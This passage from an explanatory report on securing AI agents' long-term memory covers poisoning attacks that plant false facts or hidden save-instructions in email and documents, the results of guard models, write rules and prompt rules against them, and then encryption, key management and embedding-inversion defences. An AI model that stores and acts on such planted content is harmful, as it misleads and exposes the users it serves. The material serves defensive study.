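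With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidate entries that reached the memory check, the highest of which scored 0.4. This left the memory clean but empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the system accepted 82 of 151 candidates, each with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. The guard model evidently gave the poisoned entries high scores because of the attackers' justifications.

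Sunil and colleagues conclude that such a system needs a carefully calibrated threshold. In the Gemini run, though, the 54 poisoned and 28 harmless entries that the system accepted all had the same score, so no threshold could have separated them. A later filter that relied on that score would also have let the poisoned entries through.

The software also judged whether an answer was correct by comparing it with the right answer from the dataset. A hospital using the agent would not have the right answers in advance, so the score would have to be calculated without its most reliable component.

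The study's results were more encouraging when the memory already held correct entries. With no defence and an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. With six correct entries already stored, two of them about the targeted patient, those rates fell to 7% and zero. The agent retrieved only the three entries most similar to the question, and the correct ones tended to displace the planted ones. When it retrieved ten, the rates rose to 38% and 27%. The experiment used a single pair of patients, and all the models are old, from 2024 or early 2025.

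*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent test that used GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems, each filled with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack. This history did little to keep planted text out of memory. Four of the systems still stored it, at least in part, more than 95% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, did so 48% of the time, possibly because it saves only the facts that a model extracts from a session. The history did make the planted text less likely to influence the agent afterwards, and the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at most 5% of later tasks. But each run included multiple tasks, and with a system called Memora, the attack succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

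### Detecting an instruction and verifying a claim

Screening can, at least in principle, detect an instruction aimed at the agent, because a message from a stranger should not be telling the agent what to remember. A false claim is harder to detect because it may contain nothing unusual. If the colleague in note (c) had really changed addresses, the genuine message could have been identical except for the address. A screen that checks only the text cannot determine which address belongs to the colleague, so it has no basis for storing one message and refusing the other.

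Karunanidhi tested this with 360 plain false statements, written as ordinary chat. One gave the user's number of playlists as 15 instead of 20. The Aegis pipeline that had caught 83% of the injections in tool outputs refused none of the 360. The false statements made up 1.2% of the memory and cut the share of questions the assistant answered correctly from 85% to 30%.

PromptArmor's 42.5% on MPBench attacks that resemble ordinary content does not necessarily contradict this result, because some of those attacks describe things that are suspicious in themselves, such as a policy of entering one's password on an outside website. A judging model can flag such a policy without knowing the company's real one. It would have much less basis for flagging a wrong number of playlists or a wrong address.

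To verify a claim, the software needs information from outside the text. It could compare note (c) with the store, which holds the colleague's old address. The two addresses conflict, but they would also conflict if the change of address were genuine. The software could also check the note against its source, the email, but the email fully supports it.

*A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such checks work. Teams of six agents proposed true and false claims for a shared memory, based on invented sources. A-MemGuard, a published consistency check, rejected only 0% to 18% of the false claims, depending on the model, because the false claims came with source text that supported them. Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model than those in the earlier studies, did no better than chance as the judge, admitting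 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones.

An attacker can get around a rule that requires two independent sources by sending a second email. In the same study, such rules blocked exact copies of a false claim but admitted most of the reworded versions. They also blocked most of the true claims.

The most successful rule stored a claim only if it came from a type of source marked as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. It admitted 12% to 16% of the false claims and 13% to 48% of the true ones. For note (c), the equivalent rule would accept new addresses only from the company directory. That protects the employee as long as the source is labelled correctly. When Li and colleagues labelled a false source as an official register, an agent that relied on the memory repeated the false claim in 70% of cases.

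### Narrow write policies

If software can't tell a true address from a false one, the developer can restrict what the agent may save and from which sources. Dash and colleagues call precise, limited write policies the simplest first line of defence. One such policy saves only what the user has typed and asked the agent to remember. It would allow note (a) and exclude note (c) without anyone having to check the address. Another excludes certain subjects, so the assistant never saves contact details, permissions or payment instructions from incoming mail.

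The difference between the two agents in MPBench supports this advice. OpenClaw, which is more conservative about what it saves, stored 8% of the false facts presented as ordinary knowledge, while Hermes stored 65%. The agents differ in other ways too, so OpenClaw's caution may not explain the whole gap. Hermes, for instance, condenses its memory after only 2,200 characters, which gives an attacker more opportunities.

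Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested restrictions on writing more directly. Their attack hides text in a document to make an assistant save an invented fact about the user. With no defence, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of the planted preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64%. The researchers then added a rule to the system prompt against forming memories from outside content. The results varied enormously between models:

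- A simply worded rule reduced the rate to zero on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only to 95% on GPT-5.5.
- A rule whose wording an automated search had optimised brought GPT-5.5 down to 1% and Kimi K2.6 to 6%. When the researchers adapted the attack to that rule, the rates rose to 15% and 65%. Claude and Gemini stayed at zero.
- Marking outside text with tags, together with a strict reminder not to save anything from it, kept GPT-5.5 below 5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro still saved 79%.

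Under both versions of the rule, the assistants still saved things when users directly asked them to. A rule in a prompt works only if the model follows it, and the attacker's text in the same context pushes the model to break it. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) therefore pairs its saving policy with a second check at retrieval.

A program can enforce a policy more reliably than a prompt can, for example by making the save function available only after the user has typed a request. The program must then distinguish typed text from pasted text, because a pasted email may also contain the word "remember". The policy also makes the assistant much less convenient to use. It would have removed 96% of the memory entries in the ChatGPT research mentioned earlier, and the office assistant would lose note (b), the project deadline.

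*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less drastic arrangement, in which the agent may store outside content but it remains untrusted, and the main model sees only a reference to it. Before a value is released, the user or a verifying model must approve it on a screen that shows the exact value, its source and the user's original request. Jiang and colleagues proved that outside content can reach a sensitive action, such as sending an email, only after this approval, and they checked the core of the proof by computer. In a test with memories planted in one session to take effect in a later one, no attack succeeded when the verifier was the agent's own model or a small separate one.

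With this system, the assistant would have to show the employee the colleague's new address before sending the contract there. The proof guarantees that somebody authorised the address, not that the address is correct. If the employee believes the email, they will approve the address and the contract will go to the attacker.

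## Encrypting the stored records and managing the keys

Suppose no redactor removed the clinic password from note (a) and no screen rejected the false address in note (c). The assistant then writes all three notes to its store, where only encryption protects them.

### How authenticated encryption works

Some forms of encryption hide a text but can't show whether anyone has changed it. Authenticated encryption does both, and a common choice is AES-GCM. It combines AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 128-bit blocks under a secret key, with a procedure called Galois/Counter Mode. Dworkin (2007), in *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, specified the procedure for NIST, the US standards institute. The program supplies four inputs:

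- a secret key *K*, chosen at random
- a nonce *N*, a value that the program must never use twice with the same key, but which it can store openly next to the record
- the plaintext *P*, here the note
- associated data *A*, which the algorithm protects from changes but does not hide

The output is a ciphertext *C*, the same length as the note, and a tag *T*, usually 128 bits long. To decrypt, the program supplies *K*, *N*, *A*, *C* and *T*, and gets back either *P* or an error.

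To encrypt the note, the algorithm runs AES on the nonce followed by a counter that goes up by one for each block. It then XORs the resulting stream of random-looking bits with the note, which flips each bit of the note where the stream has a 1. To compute the tag, it uses the blocks of *A* and *C*, and their lengths, as the coefficients of a polynomial. It evaluates the polynomial at a secret point *H* derived from the key and masks the result with one more AES output.

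Without the tag, the ciphertext would be easy to tamper with. An intruder who knew that note (b) gave the deadline as 14 May could change it to 24 May by flipping two bits, without the key. The tag ensures that the program gets an error instead of the altered note. A random guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right. Dworkin describes forgeries that are more likely to succeed, and their chances increase with the length of the message, but they are still negligible for a short note.

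Reusing a nonce removes much of this protection. Two notes encrypted with the same key and nonce share the same stream, so anyone who knows the text of one can work out the other, up to the length of the known text. The attacker can probably also calculate *H* and then forge valid tags. Dworkin considers keeping nonces unique almost as important as keeping the key secret.

A program can count its nonces upwards or choose them at random. A counter has to survive a crash, so *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) suggests saving a value several steps ahead of the one in use. Random nonces avoid this problem but can repeat, and Dworkin limits them to 2^32 encryptions per key. That many nonces form about 2^63 pairs, and two random 96-bit nonces match with probability 2^−96, so the chance of any repeat is about 2^−33, or roughly one in nine billion.

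One assistant will never get near this limit, but a service that used a single key for a million users, each adding 100 records a day, would reach it in about six weeks. NIST is revising the standard, and its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant that might allow 2^64 encryptions per key. The revision will also drop tags shorter than 96 bits.

### Records moved between users

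A valid tag shows that someone with the key produced the ciphertext, but it doesn't show where the ciphertext belongs. AWS gives the example of an address book that stores users' encrypted postal addresses in a shared table. A user who can modify the table can replace another user's encrypted address with her own without encrypting or decrypting anything.

An intruder in the assistant's database could do the same with notes. Suppose the employee is user 17 and note (b) is record 41. A colleague, user 23, has a deadline for a different project in record 8. If the assistant encrypts both notes with the same key and no associated data, the intruder can copy the ciphertext, nonce and tag from record 8 into record 41, and the assistant will then tell the employee the wrong deadline.

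To prevent this, the program can include the user and record numbers as associated data. The tag on the colleague's note then covers user 23 and record 8. When the program reads the employee's record 41, it supplies user 17 and record 41, and decryption fails even though the key is correct. The program must take these numbers from the request it is handling, because the intruder can copy any numbers kept in the stored record along with the ciphertext.

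McGrew warns that the program must also combine the numbers unambiguously. If it joins the digits, user 1's record 23 and user 12's record 3 both become "123", and an intruder can swap the two records. Giving each number a fixed width prevents this.

The RSA Conference, a series of security conferences, explains that metadata stored as associated data stays readable, and that AWS's audit logs record the values a program supplies when it uses a key. A user number is therefore a better choice than an email address for identifying someone in this data.

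### Old copies that still pass

Associated data doesn't stop the database operator described in the background section from restoring last month's copy of note (b). The old copy's user number, record number and tag are all still valid, so the assistant gives the employee an outdated deadline. Dworkin notes that GCM does not itself prevent such replays, and McGrew leaves preventing them to the surrounding system.

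Dworkin suggests two remedies, both for messages. The receiver can watch for nonces it has seen before, but this is of little use for a memory store because the assistant normally reads the same note many times. The sender can also put a sequence number or time stamp in the associated data. For a stored note, this helps only if the program knows which version to expect. If the list of current versions is in the same database, the operator can restore an earlier copy of the whole database, and the versions will still match.

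The program therefore needs at least one value that the operator can't restore to an earlier state, such as a counter in a separate service that goes up with every write. The program includes the counter's value in its authenticated list of current records. A restored list would have a lower number than the service, so the program could refuse to continue. This also reveals deleted records, which leave no tag to check. But an honest restore after a disk failure looks the same, so somebody has to approve it.

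Restoring a whole machine from a snapshot can weaken the encryption. If the snapshot contains the nonce counter, the assistant may encrypt new notes with nonces it has already used.

### Envelope encryption and access to the key

The assistant needs the key to read its notes, but a key stored next to the records would be available to anyone who copied them. Envelope encryption, as AWS describes it, uses two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the records, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. In a typical cloud system, the wrapping key stays inside a separate key service. To store a note, the program takes three steps:

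1. It asks the key service for a data key, and receives one copy in plain form and one encrypted, or wrapped, copy.
2. It encrypts the note with the plain copy.
3. It stores the wrapped copy with the note and erases the plain copy from its working memory.

To read the note, the program sends the wrapped data key to the key service. The service checks the program's identity and, if its policy allows, returns the data key unencrypted. Somebody who steals only the stored records can't unwrap the data key. The owner can also replace the wrapping key without re-encrypting the notes, since only the small data keys need rewrapping.

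Amazon's AgentCore Memory handles encryption for the developer. According to AWS's *Data encryption*, AgentCore keeps its data in two of Amazon's general storage services and encrypts it by default with keys that AWS owns. AWS's *Encryption at rest for AgentCore Evaluations*, which covers another part of the same platform, says customers cannot view or manage AWS-owned keys, or audit their use. For sensitive information, AWS's *Encrypt your Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory* recommends considering a customer-managed key, which lets the customer set its policy and disable it. AWS also offers an automatic compliance check that flags any memory without a customer-managed key.

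The service can still read notes encrypted with a customer-managed key, because it has to search and summarise them. The key also doesn't separate users, because the developer sets one key for an entire memory. AgentCore separates users with namespaces, which are storage paths that can include a user's identifier, and AWS advises developers to limit the paths that each agent's identity can open. If the developer sets these limits wrongly, one user's agent could read another user's notes even though every record is encrypted.

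Anyone who steals an authorised identity can get the notes decrypted too. An example policy from AWS allows use of the key only for requests that come through AgentCore, so a thief could not ask the key service directly to decrypt copied records. But if the stolen identity also has permission to read the memory, the thief could request the notes from AgentCore and receive them decrypted.

Such thefts are common. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) summarises the security company Wiz's analysis of infected machines, in which AWS credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets. What a thief can do with these credentials depends on their permissions, and many of the credentials probably have nothing to do with agents. For consumer assistants, a stolen login session can be enough to get into an account. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Warning*, reports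 that malware has taken authenticated Claude sessions from browsers and given attackers access to the victims' accounts. The attackers used up the victims' paid allowances, but they could presumably also read any saved conversations visible in the accounts.

### Reading the false note

The assistant has encrypted notes (a), (b) and (c) as records 40, 41 and 42 of user 17. The employee asks it to send the colleague the draft contract, and the search selects record 42. The program fetches the ciphertext, nonce, tag and wrapped data key. The key service authenticates the assistant and unwraps the data key.

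The program then checks the tag against the ciphertext and the numbers (17, 42). The tag matches because nobody has changed the record since the assistant wrote it. The program decrypts the note and puts the stranger's address into the context.

The program would have rejected the record if an intruder had altered a single letter of that address in the database. But the address was already false when the assistant encrypted it, so the encryption protects it just as it protects the clinic appointment and the deadline.

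### Four places to encrypt

A system can encrypt the notes at different points between the disk and the user. The attackers in this table are those from the background section.

| Encryption | Who can read the notes | Attackers it stops | What the user or developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Any program with access to the files while the machine is running | A storage thief who takes the disk while the machine is off | No search functions; if the disk key is lost, so are the contents |
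| Database | The database software and everyone it answers, including its operator | A storage thief who copies the raw files or encrypted backups | No search functions; restoring a backup requires its key |
| Field-level, by the agent's program | The program and anyone who can use its identity | A storage thief; a database operator who tries to read or alter a note, but not one who deletes or restores records | The database can't search the encrypted text; old notes need old keys |
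| Client-held key, with the agent on the user's device | The device, and the model's operator if a note goes to a remote model | The same attackers, and the company that hosts the store | The host can't search or summarise the notes; a lost key makes them unrecoverable |

None of the four stops the remaining attackers, such as malware with the agent's access or another user of a shared search, because an authorised program decrypts the note before it reaches them.

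Database encryption can also fail to stop a thief who finds a cloud folder with a faulty access policy. If the storage service decrypts files for anyone allowed to open the folder, the thief gets them unencrypted. Requiring separate permission to use the key helps, because a mistake in the folder's policy then doesn't expose the files by itself.

Field-level encryption always leaves something readable, since the database needs some way to find a record. AWS's *Which fields are encrypted and signed?* describes a software library that authenticates each record's primary key, the value that identifies it, but never encrypts it. AWS explains that if the primary key were encrypted, the database would have to scan the whole table. A developer who uses "fertility-clinic-march" as an identifier therefore reveals much of note (a), however well the program encrypts the rest. Embeddings are a harder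 problem because the software has to compare them with one another.

### Agents that keep plain files

Many agents on people's own computers don't encrypt their memory. In the OpenClaw theft described in the background section, the malware copied the agent's memory as ordinary text files. Hudson Rock expects such files to contain daily logs of the user's activities, private messages and calendar events. It also warns that the stolen device key might give access to encrypted logs.

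Since then, more malware has begun to target agents' files. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* examined the collection rules of such malware and found that several families now search for data from Claude, Cursor, Codex and other tools. The files can include prompt histories, conversation databases and access tokens, sometimes in plain text. Over three months, the security company Gen detected two of these families, Amatera and Remus, among tens of thousands of its Windows users. These are detections, and Gen's software may well have stopped many of the infections.

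Rubín says that criminals can often add another agent to the list remotely, without rebuilding the malware or infecting the machine again. Coker (2026) reports a similar expansion in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*. Earlier versions of the Aoki malware took data from browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, while the newest also takes configuration files and tokens from AI tools. The malware mainly collects credentials, and Coker does not mention notes.

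Encrypting these files would make theft harder, but Rubín warns that malware may still obtain the data if the key is stored beside the database, or if the application unlocks everything for any program the user runs. Rubín recommends keeping access tokens in the operating system's protected store for keys and passwords, and an agent could keep its memory key there too. That would protect a stolen copy of the files, but malware running as the user might still request the key or wait for the agent to decrypt a note.

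Rubín considers it just as important to keep less data, which redaction helps with, and to use tokens that expire quickly.

### Copies outside the encrypted store

Suppose the assistant encrypts all three notes correctly. When it answers a question about the clinic, note (a) enters the context decrypted, and a developer's debugging trace may record all of it. The mail tool may also log the message it sends. If the trace and the log are unencrypted, a thief can read the appointment there without accessing the memory store.

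Cloud services don't necessarily protect these copies by default. AgentCore has a gateway that passes an agent's requests to outside tools and returns their answers. According to AWS, the gateway's activity logs and tool names are not encrypted by default. A developer has to check what the gateway logs to know how much of a note ends up there.

Caches create further copies. A program may keep decrypted notes in working memory to avoid calling the key service each time it needs them, and the operating system may write part of that memory to disk. A language model also keeps intermediate results for the text in its context, known as the KV cache. Forough and colleagues include this cache, conversation histories and search databases in their definition of memory confidentiality. Even when the store is encrypted, the operator of the cloud hardware can read the context from the running machine's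 memory, which enclaves are meant to prevent.

Backups made before the developer turned on encryption still contain unencrypted notes. Restoring an encrypted backup requires the key, so the organisation needs a copy of the key that would survive an accident that destroys the database. It should store that copy separately from the backups, because otherwise whoever steals them gets the key as well.

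### Deleting notes by destroying their keys

Finding and erasing every copy of a note is hard, especially in backups. If all the copies are encrypted, the owner can destroy the key, which makes them unreadable at once. This also follows RAND's advice to encrypt memory that the agent no longer needs.

The scope of a key determines what the owner can delete by destroying it. If note (a) has its own data key, the assistant can remove that note alone. If all the employee's notes share a key, destroying it also removes the project deadline. An AgentCore memory with one customer-managed key may hold notes from many users, so destroying that key to satisfy one person's request would erase everyone's notes.

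Envelope encryption complicates deletion because the program usually stores the wrapped data key with the note. Deleting both from the live database leaves copies in earlier backups, and anyone who can still use the wrapping key can decrypt the note from those. For the deletion to work, the owner must destroy the wrapping key or keep the data keys out of ordinary backups. But a data key without a backup is easy to lose, and the note can't be recovered without it.

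Destroying the key has no effect on copies that were not encrypted with it, such as the plain-text trace or the tool's log. Notes derived from the original are also easy to miss. Suppose note (a) was combined with other notes into a summary, "Has regular fertility appointments on Hill Street," before the employee asked the assistant to forget the original. The summary is a new record with its own key, so it remains readable after the original is gone.

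Memory services may also keep old versions deliberately. According to AWS, when AgentCore merges records, it marks outdated ones as invalid but keeps them so that investigators can reconstruct the history. This helps to trace a poisoned memory, but it also means that correcting a record does not erase the original. If the employee tells the assistant that the clinic appointment was a mistake, the assistant may stop mentioning it while the service still holds the original record and the key to read it.

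## Searching and processing memory without exposing it

Suppose the assistant encrypts the text of note (a) but leaves its embedding unencrypted so that the database can search it. A thief who copies the database can't decrypt the note, but may be able to reconstruct its text from the embedding, an attack called embedding inversion.

Encrypting the embeddings in the same way would stop the thief but also break the search. The database finds relevant notes by comparing the embedding of the employee's request with those of the notes, usually by their inner product, *x*₁*y*₁ + *x*₂*y*₂ + … For embeddings of length 1, the inner product is largest when both point in the same direction. Ordinary encryption turns even two nearly identical embeddings into unrelated ciphertexts, so comparing the ciphertexts doesn't show which notes are relevant.

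If the store is small, the assistant's own program could avoid the problem by decrypting all the embeddings into its working memory and searching them there. Five thousand embeddings of 1,536 numbers take up only about 31 MB at four bytes per number. The risk is greater when a separate cloud database does the searching, because its operator and anyone who copies its files can get the embeddings.

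### Reconstructing a note from its embedding

A method called vec2text, first published in 2023, works by guessing and correcting:

1. A model called the inverter turns the stolen embedding into a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that produced the stolen embedding.
3. Another model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, the difference between them and the text of the guess, and writes a new guess.

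The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guess's embedding stops getting closer to the stolen one. For note (a), the inverter might start with "medical appointment in March", and the corrector might then add the kind of clinic or the street, because it has learned from millions of examples which changes in wording move an embedding in a given direction.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained both models on 8.8 million short web passages to attack three embedding models. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the training took about 62 hours on five GPUs. They tried to recover 800 texts of each of five kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long, with at most five corrections. The table gives the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces.

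| Kind of text | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base (older, open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The first sentence of note (a) is 61 characters long, just within the tested range. But the health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not clinical notes, and many probably used easily guessed stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details. A made-up password like "tulip-482" may well be harder to recover than ordinary words.

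An attacker may also be able to recover more than these results show. With its strongest settings, the original version of vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts (roughly 25 words) exactly, though it was tested on different texts. Even an inexact reconstruction can reveal the sensitive part of the note, for example if it gets the street wrong but includes "fertility clinic" and "March".

Deleting a note may not protect its text. Some vector databases only mark the note's embedding as deleted and leave the numbers in place, and *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that an attacker can still reconstruct text from them.

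### Attacks that need less access

The attacker in these tests knows which embedding model the victim uses and can run any text through it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares newer attacks with fewer requirements. ZSInvert and Zero2Text still query the embedding model, but they use a general language model to write and improve guesses at the original text, so the attacker doesn't have to train an inverter. TEIA doesn't query the victim's embedding model. It learns to imitate the model from a small leaked set of texts and their embeddings, though its reconstructions are rough. Every attack in the comparison requires either access to the embedding model or some leaked data.

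Keeping the embedding model's name secret offers little protection. Raelijohn and colleagues identified a hidden model from search results alone. They sent a question to the search system, ran the same question through each of 13 candidate models on a copy of the documents, and ruled out every candidate that returned a different set. Of the 7,433 questions generated for this purpose, 1,249 could each identify the right model on its own when the search returned three documents, and 4,547 could when it returned five.

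The method needs a copy of the documents, so it suits public collections better than a private memory store. But someone who steals the store might find the model's name in a configuration file. The length of the embeddings also narrows down the possible models, since the three in the table produce embeddings of 1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers respectively.

### Noise and shadow queries

One defence adds a small random number to each number in an embedding. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, tested it with GTR embeddings, alongside a new defence that stores embeddings of made-up search queries instead of embeddings of the documents. The table shows their results for a collection of scientific abstracts, cut to 32 tokens each because the attack model handles only that length. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Search quality (NDCG) is higher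 when relevant documents rank nearer the top, and word recovery (ROUGE-1) is higher when the reconstruction shares more words with the original.

| Defence | Search quality | Word recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.243 | 0.935 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.242 | 0.847 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.230 | 0.363 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.02 | 0.206 | 0.220 |
| Ten shadow queries per document | 0.281 | 0.277 |

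With a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of the 768 numbers, the noise has a total length of about 0.01 × √768 ≈ 0.28, more than a quarter of the embedding's length. This noise reduced search quality by about 5%, and the attacker could still recover much of the wording. Doubling it protected the text better but reduced search quality by about 15%. The attack model was trained on clean embeddings, so an attacker who trained one on noisy embeddings might recover more.

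Differential privacy provides a formal guarantee for noise of this kind. Apart from a small permitted failure probability, replacing one record with another can make any output at most e^ε times as likely. At ε = 1, a fairly strong setting, the factor is about 2.7. Kurilenko (2026), in *SHARD*, calibrated noise to this standard and found that search became useless, with a quality of at most 0.011. Search stayed as good as it was without noise only at ε = 32,768, which guarantees practically nothing. At that setting, an attacker could still match at least 99.5% of the noisy embeddings to their originals.

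To create shadow queries, a language model reads each document and writes ten queries that a user might type to find it. The system stores the embeddings of these queries in random order, with a separate list that links each one to its document. For note (a), the queries might include "When is Anna's clinic appointment?" and "clinic on Hill Street". If the employee asks something similar, the search finds the stored query and then uses the list to find the note.

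Across the ten collections that Feng and colleagues tested, word recovery averaged 0.91 without a defence, 0.40 with noise and 0.27 with shadow queries. They also tested an attacker who knew about the shadow queries. This attacker searched for query embeddings that seemed to belong to the same document, reconstructed the queries and had a language model piece the document together. Average word recovery rose to 0.34, still below the 0.40 with noise. Search quality stayed close to an undefended system's on most collections but fell noticeably on two.

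But these scores measure wording, and shadow queries are designed to preserve meaning. On most of the collections, the ten queries together contained more than 60% of the words in the document. An attacker who recovers just one query, "When is the fertility appointment?", has little of note (a)'s wording but most of what the employee would want to keep private. An attacker who also gets the list that links queries to documents doesn't need to guess which queries belong together.

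### Secret scaling and rotation

Other defences disguise the embeddings with a secret while trying to keep them fully searchable. The simplest multiplies every embedding by the same secret positive number, which changes all the inner products by the same factor and so leaves the ranking unchanged. But this changes only the length of each embedding, so an attacker can undo it by normalising, or dividing the embedding by its length. If the secret number is 5, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) becomes (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives back (0.6, 0.8). Feng and colleagues therefore do not count secret scaling as a defence.

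A secret rotation is harder to undo. Mathematically, it is a matrix *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*, where *I* is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged. The program multiplies the embeddings of both notes and requests by *Q*, and the inner products stay the same:

(*Qx*)ᵀ(*Qy*) = *x*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qy* = *x*ᵀ*y*

In two dimensions, say note (a) has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the request has (0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A quarter turn changes them to (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and the inner product is still 0.96. The database can search as before, but a standard inversion model can't turn the rotated embeddings back into text.

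Because every embedding has the same rotation *Q*, an attacker who knows the text of enough notes can recover it. The attacker runs those notes through the embedding model to get their original embeddings, then makes these the columns of a matrix *X* and the corresponding rotated embeddings the columns of a matrix *Y*, so that *Y* = *QX*. With as many independent pairs as an embedding has numbers, the attacker can calculate *Q* = *YX*⁻¹ and undo the rotation for every note in the store.

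Kurilenko confirmed this by experiment. After recovering the rotation from roughly that many pairs, the attack matched 99.8% of protected paragraphs to the right text in an overlapping reference collection. In another test with a single rotation, 32 known pairs were enough to match at least 90% of the protected vectors, though too few to determine the whole rotation. An attacker might create such pairs by emailing the assistant texts it is likely to save, then stealing the database and using time stamps to help find the matching records.

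The attacker may not need any pairs if the key is easy to find. The key has to stay available for searching, so an intruder could take it from the server's configuration files. *Ghost Vectors* tested rotation on 500 deleted embeddings and measured how closely vec2text's reconstructions followed the original word order, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was 0.07 with the rotation in place and 0.22 once the key was used to undo it, about the same as without any defence.

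*Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) rotates the internal data of a language model running on a remote server. The server can't look up the rotated data directly in the model's public table of word embeddings, but the paper acknowledges that here, too, attacks that first recover the rotation remain possible.

SHARD, Kurilenko's own system, makes it harder to collect enough pairs. It divides each embedding into a short, unrotated part for a rough search and a longer part that it rotates. It also sorts the notes into groups and gives each group its own rotation, so a known pair helps an attacker only with that pair's group. With 256 groups, an attacker whose pairs were scattered across them needed 8,192 pairs to reach 90%, compared with 32 when there was only one rotation.

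The unrotated part still leaks, and so do the lengths of the rotated parts, because rotation preserves length. In a test where the system issued new keys and many records had been added or removed, an attacker could use either leak to recognise at least 99.96% of the remaining records. Changing the keys after a theft would therefore not stop the thief from linking the stolen records to their versions under the new keys. Kurilenko describes SHARD as a way to limit leakage, with no cryptographic guarantee for the stored notes.

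### Searching with an encrypted request

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. With CKKS, a scheme for approximate arithmetic, a server can add two encrypted numbers or multiply an encrypted number by a known one, and the result is still encrypted. These two operations are enough to compute the inner product of an encrypted vector and a known one.

Take the request (0.6, 0.8) again, with note (a) at (0.8, 0.6) and note (b) at (−0.6, 0.8):

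1. The employee's device encrypts 0.6 and 0.8 and sends them to the server.
2. For note (a), the server multiplies the encrypted 0.6 by 0.8 and the encrypted 0.8 by 0.6, and adds the results. This gives an encryption of 0.96.
3. For note (b), it multiplies them by −0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results, which gives an encryption of 0.28.
4. The device decrypts the two scores and picks note (a).

The request and the scores stay hidden from the server. In a real system, a single ciphertext of about 0.2 MB holds the request's whole embedding.

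This is accurate and fairly fast. In Kurilenko's tests, the largest error in a score was about 0.000002, and the top-ranked document never changed. The system that SHARD builds on searched a million documents in under a second, but only because the user's device first uses a compressed index to narrow the search to 40 candidates, and the server computes encrypted scores for those alone. Each score comes back as a separate ciphertext, so one search downloads about 8 MB. These tests ran the client and server on one machine, so the timings exclude network transfer.

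SHARD needs a separate encrypted request for each group of notes it searches. Packing several requests into one ciphertext reduced the upload by 74% to 87%, but raised the median response time by 14% to 26%.

This design encrypts only the request. The server multiplies the encrypted request by the stored embeddings, so it must hold the embeddings unencrypted, though rotated. A thief who copies them can still try to undo the rotation and reconstruct the text of the notes. Encrypting the embeddings as well would prevent this, but Kurilenko considers that too much computation for a search across a million documents.

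*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 152 papers on secure retrieval and includes homomorphic encryption among the defences. About 28% of the literature it charts concerns data poisoning and only about 10% concerns preserving privacy, so private search has probably been studied far less than poisoning.

### What access patterns reveal

Even when the server can't read a request, it can see which records the request involves, known as the access pattern. In SHARD, the server sees the candidates' identifiers, the groups they belong to and the number of ciphertexts.

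A database operator who notices that the assistant retrieves record 40 shortly before each email to a fertility clinic can guess what the record is about without decrypting it. Records that the assistant often retrieves together probably concern the same subject. Kurilenko cites earlier research in which attackers reconstructed requests and data from such patterns alone.

The compressed index also leaks which documents resemble one another. In the system that came before SHARD, it preserved 67% of each document's ten nearest neighbours. If one of the employee's notes about the clinic became public, an attacker with the index could find others like it.

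Cryptographic techniques such as private information retrieval and oblivious RAM can hide access patterns. Private information retrieval lets a client fetch a record without revealing which one, and oblivious RAM keeps moving records around so that repeated accesses look unrelated. SHARD uses neither, and both add considerable work to every search.

### Running the agent inside an enclave

Even after a perfectly private search, the language model has to read the note that was found. In principle the model could also run under homomorphic encryption, but Forough and colleagues put the overhead of cryptographic methods at a factor of 100 to 10,000, which is far too slow for conversation with a large model. An enclave instead processes the notes unencrypted, in memory that the hardware prevents the operator from reading.

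Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrust*, built a prototype of an agent memory that runs this way. It uses AMD processors that can isolate and encrypt the memory of an entire virtual machine. A request goes through six steps:

1. **Measurement.** When the enclave starts, the processor computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the code it has loaded.
2. **Attestation.** The processor signs a report that contains the fingerprint. The employee's device checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint belongs to the expected program.
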